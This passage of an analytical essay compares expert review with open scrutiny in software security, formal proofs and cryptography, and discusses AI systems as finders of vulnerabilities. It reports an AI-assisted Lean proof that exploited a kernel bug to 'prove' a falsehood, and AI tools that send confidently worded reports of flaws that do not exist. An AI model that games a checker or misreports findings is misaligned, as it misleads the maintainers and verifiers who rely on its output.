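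Closed code did not prevent a long-lived flaw here, but the table doesn't show that closed code is worse, because three other cases could reverse the order.

Outsiders can see when a fix appears, so comparing how quickly flaws are fixed is easier than comparing how quickly they are found. eWeek contrasted OpenSSL's quick repair with Internet Explorer flaws that researchers had demonstrated in March 2014 and Microsoft had still not fixed when the article appeared. But OpenSSL's developers had received a private warning several days before they published their fix, so the public didn't see the whole delay.

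### Why famous cases are a biased sample

A flaw becomes famous only if somebody finds it, makes it public and persuades others that it matters. Codenomicon gave Heartbleed a memorable name, a website and a bleeding-heart logo that news outlets used widely. If OpenSSL's reviewer had noticed the missing check in 2011, Seggelmann would have added a few lines and nobody else would have heard of it. Successful review before release leaves almost no famous cases, whether the code is open or closed.

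Failures of closed software may also be less visible. Schneier notes that vendors who find a flaw in their own product fix it quietly. This could distort comparisons between open and closed software. Suppose programmers make 1,000 serious mistakes in each, and reviewers catch 950 of the open mistakes and 900 of the closed ones before release. If 40% of the remaining 50 open flaws eventually make the news, but only 10% of the remaining 100 closed ones do, the public hears about 20 open flaws and 10 closed ones. Open projects look twice as bad, although they let through half as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make closed projects look worse than they are.

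Known backdoors are an even more biased sample. We know about the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins. If someone planted a better-hidden one elsewhere in 2024 and nobody has noticed, no list of cases includes it. We therefore can't estimate from one success what share of backdoors open scrutiny catches, and the same is true of Juniper's internal review.

A short list of known flaws can be misleading in the same way. Shortly after Heartbleed, Marquess wrote that OpenSSL still had an excellent track record, considering how many people had used it for so long. This was reasonable given the number of flaws published by then, but the code contained dozens more that had not been discovered. Walden concludes that a project may have few known vulnerabilities only because it puts little effort into looking for them.

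Hindsight also makes famous failures look worse. Schneier called Heartbleed a mistake that should have been obvious in retrospect, and curl's maintainer says all 30 of curl's vulnerabilities were pretty obvious once spotted. A reader who already knows about Heartbleed's missing check sees it immediately, but Henson would have had to find it in a new feature that worked correctly whenever anyone used it honestly.

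## Cases from mathematics, cryptography and science

People usually have to check the work to find invented data or a mistake in a proof, because neither produces a symptom like the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor. The cases below differ in who checked the work, what they could see and whether any test could settle the question.

### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They had reduced the problem to a finite list of possible counterexamples and used computers to rule out each one. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's share of the programs was more than 50,000 lines and that Ferguson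 had written a separate 137,000.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees, when most journals use between one and three. The referees had both the text and the programs, and much of the checking took place in a three-year seminar at a university in Budapest. Every claim they tested was essentially correct, but the code, with its inputs and outputs, filled three gigabytes, too much for anyone to read in full. In July 2002 the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it. Henry Cohn, a journal editor who later published work on the same problem, says in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that they "just did not have the time or energy" to verify everything. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the full proof came out nearly eight years after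 its submission.

The referees had reason to be careful, because a journal had published an earlier claimed proof in 1993 and Hales himself had published counterexamples to it. But the dozen referees, with full access and several years to work, still missed the most significant error that anyone has found in Hales's proof. Hales and his collaborators discovered it while rewriting the proof in more detail. One argument was incomplete, and they needed a substantial new section to finish it. The conjecture was still true, so the referees were right to believe it.

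### What a proof assistant checks

Frustrated with the delay, Hales announced a project in 2003 to bypass the referees by using a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. A formal proof includes all the steps that mathematicians normally leave for readers to fill in, down to the axioms. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In HOL Light, the main proof assistant Hales used, the kernel has ten such rules, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. As long as the kernel works, nobody has to trust the proof's author or the rest of the software.

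The project took about 20 work-years, produced roughly half a million lines and was complete in 2014. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, though one set of inequalities needs 5,000 hours of processor time. The team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee have all run all of it, and others may have too. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report correcting hundreds of small errors along the way.

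People still have to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. For Kepler's, it says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number N of ball centres within distance r of the origin satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Dividing both sides by r³ shows that this is the right claim. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so N/r³ is the share of the container that the balls fill, apart from a small error at the edge. The inequality therefore limits that share to π/√18, about 0.74, plus c/r, which approaches zero as the container grows. A mathematician can check this in a few minutes without reading any of the half-million lines.

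Other parts of the audit need someone who knows the software to run the proof and look for extra axioms. Mark Adams, who audited the project, advises auditors to assume that the author may have cheated. Hales thinks the weakest point is a single statement that the team translated by hand from one proof assistant to another.

The formal proof also followed a new version of the argument, so Hales and colleagues do not claim to have verified the version the referees read. When AI systems translate proofs into formal language, the formal proof can also differ from the written one, so the written proof may be wrong even if the formal one is valid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the formal proof released with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

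It is easy to misstate a theorem in a proof assistant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), using Lean, now the best-known proof assistant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version looks the same, but Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, writing a statement that is trivially true, would be worse. If someone typed that n must be at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a trivial proof because no number meets both conditions.

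Some statements are too long to check quickly. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He also looked at about 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw the word "Lean" might have assumed so. Three papers in the same release that had no Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

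### When the checker itself has a bug

A proof checker's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a checker written independently in another programming language. But de Moura (2026), Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof was wrong and exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. On 28 July another user, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything would follow. Lean's developers had a repair ready within an hour of that report.

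The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson concluded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But nanoda accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that a specialised AI from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. His report is good evidence for using a second checker, provided people keep it up to date.

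Independence matters for checkers for the same reason it matters for human reviewers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had copied that part of the official kernel's design. By October, Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so the developers also translated con-leche into a different programming language.

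### The Riemann hypothesis

These tools soon had an important proof to check, that of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

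Twelve referees had spent years on a proof a thousandth as long. This time, the result was certain a day later. The announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days before the proof appeared:

- The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it before anyone had a proof to defend.
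- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof does not exploit a bug in the kernel. Several checkers, by different developers and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the proof on the university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files, confirming that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and using nanoda to check the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results they depend on. He published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the check. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, and the next day it passed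 all six checkers that Rubinstein used.

Claude helped check a proof it had found. It wrote con-leche under a developer's close supervision, and Rubinstein used Claude to run his check. With human referees, this would be a serious conflict of interest. It matters much less here because Lean's official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, and anyone who distrusts Rubinstein's run can repeat it.

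Computing power was a practical limit on openness. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier formal proof of 13 million lines, his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. A checker who depends on the author for equipment is not fully independent. For the Riemann proof, universities had their own machines.

Mathematicians also cannot learn from the check why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Explaining the ideas will probably take years, and it needs people who understand a great deal of modern number theory.

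A different attempt on the same problem was checked without a proof assistant. Also on 20 November, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Torres doesn't say whether Conrad already knew of these problems, so the reports don't prove that he had missed them. But posting the draft brought it many more readers, and some of them sent useful reports the same day.

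### Kerckhoffs's principle and the SIKE break

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key should have to be secret. An army can easily replace a stolen key, but if the design is stolen it may have to replace every machine. The principle also makes open scrutiny possible, because a designer who doesn't rely on keeping the method secret can publish it and invite people to attack it.

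SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, based on an idea from 2011. In 2017 its designers entered it in a public contest held by NIST, the American standards agency, to find encryption that quantum computers could not break. Everyone could read the full design, specialists studied it for years, and Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a deliberately weakened version. In early July 2022 NIST kept it among four candidates for further study. At the end of that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

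In SIKE, a secret key was a route through an enormous network of mathematical curves. Each user published the curve where their route ended and the positions to which the route carried certain points. The two users needed these positions to reach a shared secret, but publishing them had worried cryptographers for some time, and in 2017 one cryptographer had used them to attack altered versions of the scheme. Castryck and Decru combined the positions with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. The theorem let them guess the route a small piece at a time and check each guess, instead of guessing the whole route at once.

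Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru released the program for their attack on SIKE. Anyone could run it and watch it recover a key, so no committee had to decide whether they were correct. SIKE's designers soon accepted that the scheme was insecure, and within weeks other researchers had extended the attack to cases the original didn't cover.

It is hard to say whether this was a success for open scrutiny. The weakness had been in public view for eleven years, and the theorem needed to exploit it was older than the scheme. But the two academics found it before NIST had adopted SIKE as a standard and before much of the internet relied on it. They were specialists in this kind of mathematics, with no connection to SIKE's designers and no appointment from NIST, and they could not have examined the design if it had been secret. Another hundred readers who did not know Kani's theorem would probably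 not have helped, because they would all have had the same blind spot.

### Findings that only a few people may see

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name an algorithm, and the companies will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

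So far only a few people have been able to check this. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and have restricted access to the details. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the government announced the discoveries and called for a faster move to NIST's new standards. There is little reason to doubt that the weaknesses exist. Specialists who have the details of an attack can confirm it far more easily than they could have found it, and a government agency gains nothing by exaggerating a company's results. Both companies also now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

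Outsiders know much less about how serious the weaknesses are, and the official statements do not help much. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. Three agencies said in one that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the danger is to secrets that must be kept for many years, but a bank still has to guess which of its systems to replace first.

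Keeping an attack secret doesn't contradict Kerckhoffs's principle, which is about designs. The companies appeal to the same tradition in their statement, writing that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." The case for publishing was stronger with SIKE, because so few people used it that the attack endangered few of them. Here, publication could expose systems that will take years to replace. As with the 17 days in which a small group knew about Heartbleed, there is a good argument for secrecy until people can protect themselves. That argument gets weaker as people replace their encryption, and while the attack is secret, nobody outside can correct a mistake in the companies' assessment.

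Someone with a secret method can convince outsiders that it works without revealing it. If someone claims they can break a cipher in practice, a stranger can encrypt a random message and ask them to decrypt it. This test would work only if the attack were already practical and the companies said which cipher to use.

### The MIT paper on materials discovery

In the remaining case, nobody could test the claim, and the evidence itself was the problem. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed American company, which had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more new materials and filed 39%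 more patents. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, and David Autor, another leading economist at MIT, praised the work in the press.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research asked the two economists how the tool could have worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They could not answer his questions and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. In May the university announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server and withdrawn from consideration at the journal where the student had submitted it. Privacy rules kept the university from publishing the review's findings.

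Acemoglu and Autor were commenting on a working paper, not refereeing it, but referees might well have missed the problem too. An economist reading the paper would check whether the company had assigned the tool at random and whether the statistics supported the conclusions. Fabricated data can pass both checks. The computer scientist had no better access than other readers, but unlike most economists, he knew enough about materials research to find the story implausible.

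But he could only raise the doubt. Settling it required the power to demand the original data and evidence that the company had taken part, which the university had over its own student. Publishing the data at the start would have let more people check it for signs of fabrication, but companies rarely allow this, and a careful forger can make fake data convincing.

### When it mattered who checked

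| Case | Who checked | What they could see | Time taken | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, original proof | Twelve referees | Text and programs | Nearly eight years to full publication | Nothing did completely |
| Kepler, formal proof | The team, then others | Everything | About eleven years, mostly to write it | A proof assistant |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean's community and outside mathematicians | All the code | One day | Several independent proof checkers |
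| SIKE | Any interested cryptographer | The full design | Eleven years from the original idea | A working attack |
| Weaknesses of December 2026 | The two companies and the American government | Details withheld from the public | Not disclosed | No public test; the government treats them as real |
| MIT materials paper | Economists, a computer scientist, then MIT | The paper; MIT could ask for more | Six months | A confidential review |

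A few experts were enough when they could see the whole claim and it was small enough to check. Government specialists were presumably in this position with the companies' findings. The Kepler referees could also see the whole claim, but it was too large to check, and the *Annals* could not have solved that by choosing better mathematicians. Dividing the code among a hundred people might have helped, but someone would still have had to check that the pieces fitted together.

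Outsiders were needed when the people closest to the work all lacked the same knowledge. The missing knowledge was an old theorem in geometry for SIKE and how materials laboratories operate for the MIT paper, and in both cases one or two people supplied it. This fits Raymond's account, in which the problem is easy for someone, better than it fits the idea that accuracy grows steadily with the number of readers. It also explains why publication is useful even when few people read the work, since neither NIST nor the economists could have known in advance whom to ask.

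The choice between expert review and open scrutiny mattered least where a claim could be checked mechanically. Anyone who runs Lean on the same proof gets the same result, and a stolen key opens the same messages whoever stole it. People still have to judge some things, though far fewer. Experts had to make sure that Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis was right, and they did so in a public library where anyone could object. Running a proof assistant also can't establish whether a thousand scientists ever used an AI tool. Claims about what happened in the world, which include most of those in safety research, still depend on somebody seeing the evidence.

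## AI systems as reviewers and as a source of reports to check

Few people with the right skills read most open code, but AI systems can now do much of that reading. They are quick and cheap and don't get bored, so they could provide the review that defenders of Linus's law said was missing when Heartbleed went unnoticed. They also produce many reports that somebody has to check.

### Old flaws in OpenSSL

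On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities that its developers had not known about until the security company AISLE found them with an AI system. According to AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), OpenSSL rated one high severity, one moderate and ten low. Three had been in the code since 1998–2000, so the audits, paid developers and fuzzing tools that followed Heartbleed had missed them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

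AISLE relied on OpenSSL's maintainers to confirm its findings. The maintainers had no reason to accept weak reports, since every vulnerability they accept means more work for them, and they reject many reports or fix the problem without calling it a vulnerability. In five cases they also accepted a fix the AI system had proposed, after people at both AISLE and OpenSSL had reviewed it. A human researcher independently reported one of the twelve flaws 33 days after AISLE did.

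AISLE found all twelve of the flaws that OpenSSL announced, but it says it doesn't know how many remain in the code. It doesn't report what the search cost or how many of its reports OpenSSL rejected, so readers can't compare its efficiency with that of a human audit. OpenSSL may also be an easier target than most software that is as well known. A commenter on AISLE's post relayed the observation that none of the twelve flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's version of the library.

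Flaws have also become easier to confirm. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the data-transfer program curl, writes in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports often include a good reproducer, a set of steps or a short program that triggers the problem. Preparing one used to be a hard part of the reporter's job. Stenberg's blog is the fullest record of how AI reports have affected one project.

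Older analysis software has to build a program before examining it, and curl has too many possible build configurations to analyse them all. AI tools examine all of the source code without building it. They detect code that contradicts its comments, and they apply the rules of the internet protocols that curl is supposed to follow. But by May 2026 Stenberg had not seen an AI system report a new kind of vulnerability, only instances of familiar mistakes that everyone had missed.

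Many of AISLE's twelve flaws were also of familiar kinds, such as writing past the end of the memory allocated for some data. A patient reader could presumably have found them years earlier. This supports the view that too few people were looking carefully, even though OpenSSL was among the most closely examined programs.

### From 23,019 candidates to 75 repairs

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers have equally capable AI. About 50 partner organisations use Mythos Preview on their own code, and Anthropic has used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures in this table are for the open-source projects as of 22 May 2026 and come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). "Severe" means high or critical severity.

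| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated severe by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by specialists | 1,752 |
| Judged to be real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Judged to be real and severe | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Severe flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all of the assessments. They confirmed nine in ten of the model's findings as real flaws, but far fewer as severe. The 530 reports include some flaws that no specialist had assessed, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly.

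Maintainers had patched only 14% of the severe flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons. Many of the reports were recent, and developers normally get 90 days before the details become public. Some projects repair a flaw without announcing it, so the count misses some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Later figures make the first reason less convincing. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629, according to Anthropic (2026). Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, developers had patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Over the same period, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers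 patched about three. Quiet repairs would narrow that gap, but would close it only if they were very common.

Finding software flaws used to be the slow part, but a model can now find thousands of candidate flaws while people are still working through the first few hundred. A specialist has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, check whether somebody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the flaw, write and test a repair, work out which versions it affects and explain it to users, who still have to install the new version. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, so scanning another thousand projects would have lengthened the list without making anyone's software safer that month.

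The delay is shorter where an organisation can assign its own staff to the repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies repairing their own code. Open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers, who don't choose when reports arrive.

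In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic now partly addresses this on its dashboard by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether it matches. Until then, the hash can't show whether the flaw is real, and the dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records.

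### The end of curl's bounty

curl had paid outsiders for valid vulnerability reports since April 2019. In July 2025 Stenberg complained that about 20% of submissions were AI "slop" and that only 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, as AISLE recounts. Some of the slop described flaws that did not exist, in confident and technical language, so a maintainer might need hours to be sure that nothing was wrong. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

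During the same months, curl received some of its most useful reports from people using AI. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. The maintainers already ran several conventional analysis tools and fixed everything those reported, yet Rogers's first list led to about 50 fixes. Two more lists followed, with another 205 items. By May 2026 Stenberg credited AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

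A rule against AI-assisted reports would have excluded many of the worst reports and some of the best. Stenberg opposes ignoring AI-assisted reports because a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

The junk reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that from March 2026, reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026, Stenberg compares the 18 reports received on one day in May to two months' worth in 2024.

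Good reports turned out to be more tiring than bad ones. A maintainer can close a report of an invented flaw once somebody has recognized that it is false, but a real flaw needs a repair, an explanation and a new release. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife became worried about his hours.

In July 2026 curl stopped taking vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, told anyone who found a flaw to wait until 3 August. During the break the maintainers worked on neglected features and documentation, and nobody bought a support contract to get faster attention. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, judged that the pause had almost no downside for the people involved, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

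Reports were fairly rare in mid-August, according to *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026, but by October they were arriving in large numbers again. That month the project prepared a release fixing 22 vulnerabilities, beating the record of 18 that Stenberg had announced in the summer. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) rated one of the 22 as high severity, only the third such flaw in curl since 2021. Anyone who had found it in July would have had to wait. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

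### Why one project confirms 11% and another 94%

By November, the outside firms working for Anthropic had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That same month, curl's maintainers reviewed 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects that have signed up. They confirmed five, or 11%, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

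The maintainers classed 36 of the remaining findings as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all, and one as completely wrong. Its proposed fix would have replaced safe code with unsafe code, creating the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, and only four were false in the strict sense. The system usually found real problems in curl, but it was bad at judging whether they mattered for security.

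Much of the gap between 11% and 94% therefore seems to come from what people count. Anthropic's figure includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach them. curl's maintainers were also raising their standard at the time, because they had seen too many reports that combined its options in ways no real program would. The samples differ too, since curl is one carefully maintained program and Anthropic's firms reviewed findings from hundreds of programs.

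The same thing had happened on a smaller scale earlier in the year, when a scan of curl with Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and the other three were documented behaviour.

A company advertising its system's accuracy will quote the share of findings that are real, but a maintainer deciding whether to accept another scan needs to know how many findings will be worth their time. Anyone comparing the two figures should ask who decided which findings were real and which were worth the time.

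### Deposits, reputation and invitation

Projects that receive too many poor reports can try to deter the people who send them. The simplest filter is a form asking whether the reporter used AI. According to the open-source news site LWN, this worked for three or four of curl's reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports.

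Commenters under AISLE's post proposed a deposit. One suggested that a reporter might have to stake $1,000 and get it back with a $10,000 prize if the maintainers accepted the report. Suppose that a reporter thinks the report will succeed with probability q. With prize R and deposit d, the expected gain is

qR − (1 − q)d

which is positive only if q is greater than d/(R + d). With these amounts the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. A reporter whose submissions succeed 5% of the time would lose $450 on average, while one who succeeds 16% of the time would gain $760. Without a deposit, both have a reason to keep sending reports.

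The same commenters pointed out that many honest people would not risk $1,000 on someone else's judgement, and that a project that keeps the deposits of rejected reporters has a reason to reject them. One suggested allowing reporters a few mistakes before charging them, and another thought even a $10 deposit might deter people who send hundreds of reports. They were reasoning about incentives and had no results from a project that had tried deposits. A deposit also makes little sense for curl now that it offers no prize, because an honest reporter could only lose money.

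Ending bug bounties is another way to filter reports, and curl has tried it. Reports fell in the weeks after the bounty ended, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some slop still arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, was unsure which change had mattered. Reports surged after the project returned to HackerOne in March, still without paying for them. The models had also improved by then, so better tools may have done more to reduce slop than ending the bounty did.

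Stenberg would like to rely more on reputation. A project could limit how many reports a new account may send, and projects could share records of reporters' past behavior. This would make a ban harder to escape. But a newcomer has no record, and a score that mainly punished mistakes could shut out people who are good at finding flaws. In the experiment with 30 developers, such people also tended to send more false reports.

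Accepting reports by invitation has the most encouraging record. After its first reports through HackerOne, AISLE began sending findings privately to curl's security team. It sent more than 30 further issues and says most were valid. Rogers's lists also came through direct contact. In both cases the maintainers already knew that the sender did good work, so these results don't show how a project should choose among strangers. If curl had accepted reports only from people it already knew, it would not have discovered either sender.

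Since 26 October 2026, curl has been trying something closer to open scrutiny. Reporters now post low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, while more serious ones stay private. Anyone can comment on whether a report is correct, object to its severity or help fix the flaw. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share it. Attackers can also read the reports, and may learn of a flaw weeks before users receive the fixed version. curl accepts that risk for minor flaws because its small expert team can no longer do all the triage itself.

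### Reports about research papers

Triaging AI-generated error reports is even harder in research than in software, because a claimed error rarely comes with a test that reproduces it. A maintainer can check a reported crash by running the program on the given input, but checking a claim that a trial's control group was badly chosen requires someone who knows the subject to read the paper and think about it.

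The share of false reports also depends on how many of the papers are wrong. Suppose a system detects 80% of papers with a serious error and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Given 1,000 papers of which 100 have a serious error, it flags 80 flawed papers and 90 sound ones, so almost half of its reports are right. If only ten of the 1,000 papers are flawed, it flags eight of them and 99 sound ones, so about 7% of its reports are right. A system that looks useful on hurried preprints could therefore look useless on papers from a journal that checks them well.

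AI reports may still be useful when somebody can check them. The readers who used AI models to find problems in Masullo's attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis sent their reports to mathematicians who could follow the argument. An editor with a thousand flagged papers in twenty fields would first have to find experts who could check the reports.

curl's experience with code review gives some idea of how an editor might combine human and AI reviewers. Stenberg considers human reviews much better overall, because people catch different things and keep a change in line with the project's design. Yet on a complicated change, after the people can find nothing more, AI reviewers often still point out a problem or two that is worth fixing. A referee might get similar help with a long paper, provided the referee reads the paper first and doesn't just edit what the AI wrote.

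### Do copies of one model count as many eyes?

A company can run a thousand copies of a model on the same program overnight, but this adds little when the copies vote on a question such as whether a result is sound. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the 21 language-model judges mentioned earlier, a thousand copies would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8 independent votes. Copies of a single model probably agree with each other even more than those judges did.

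Searching for errors is different, because only one reviewer has to find a given flaw. A model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so a second run may find what the first missed. But every run may miss some of the same flaws. Suppose that a model can never detect 30% of a program's flaws and has a 30% chance per run of finding each of the others. Ten runs would find 68% of all the flaws, and twenty runs would find 70%, its maximum. If ten of the twenty runs used a second model that was equally good but whose undetectable flaws were unrelated to the first's, they would find 90%.

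Nobody has measured how far the blind spots of real models overlap in this way, and the evidence from software is mixed. The curl project now gets detailed duplicate reports so similar that Stenberg thinks people could not have written them independently. The security company VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps would be rare if different systems were searching at random through a very large number of flaws.

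However, new tools have kept finding flaws in curl after others had finished. In a post linked from *Daniel's week* of 5 September 2026, AISLE claimed that it had discovered six curl vulnerabilities after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE sells a competing system, and the comparison must cover only a particular set of scans, since Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability in May. Still, the claim fits Stenberg's view that people can get more out of an existing model by prompting it differently. Two researchers who use the same model in different ways may therefore count as separate reviewers, for much the same reason Raymond gave, that contributors bring different tools and habits.

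A team that wants another opinion should probably change the model, the instructions or the person in charge before running the same search again. This matters most when an AI system wrote the work, because another copy of that system may repeat its mistake, as people do when they reread their own proofs.

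## Which kinds of AI-produced safety research outsiders can check

In two studies from 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents an alignment problem and a score to raise, with little other help. The score makes this work unusually easy for outsiders to check. Anthropic says it chose the problem in the first study because it had a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are messier.

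### A weak teacher and a strong student

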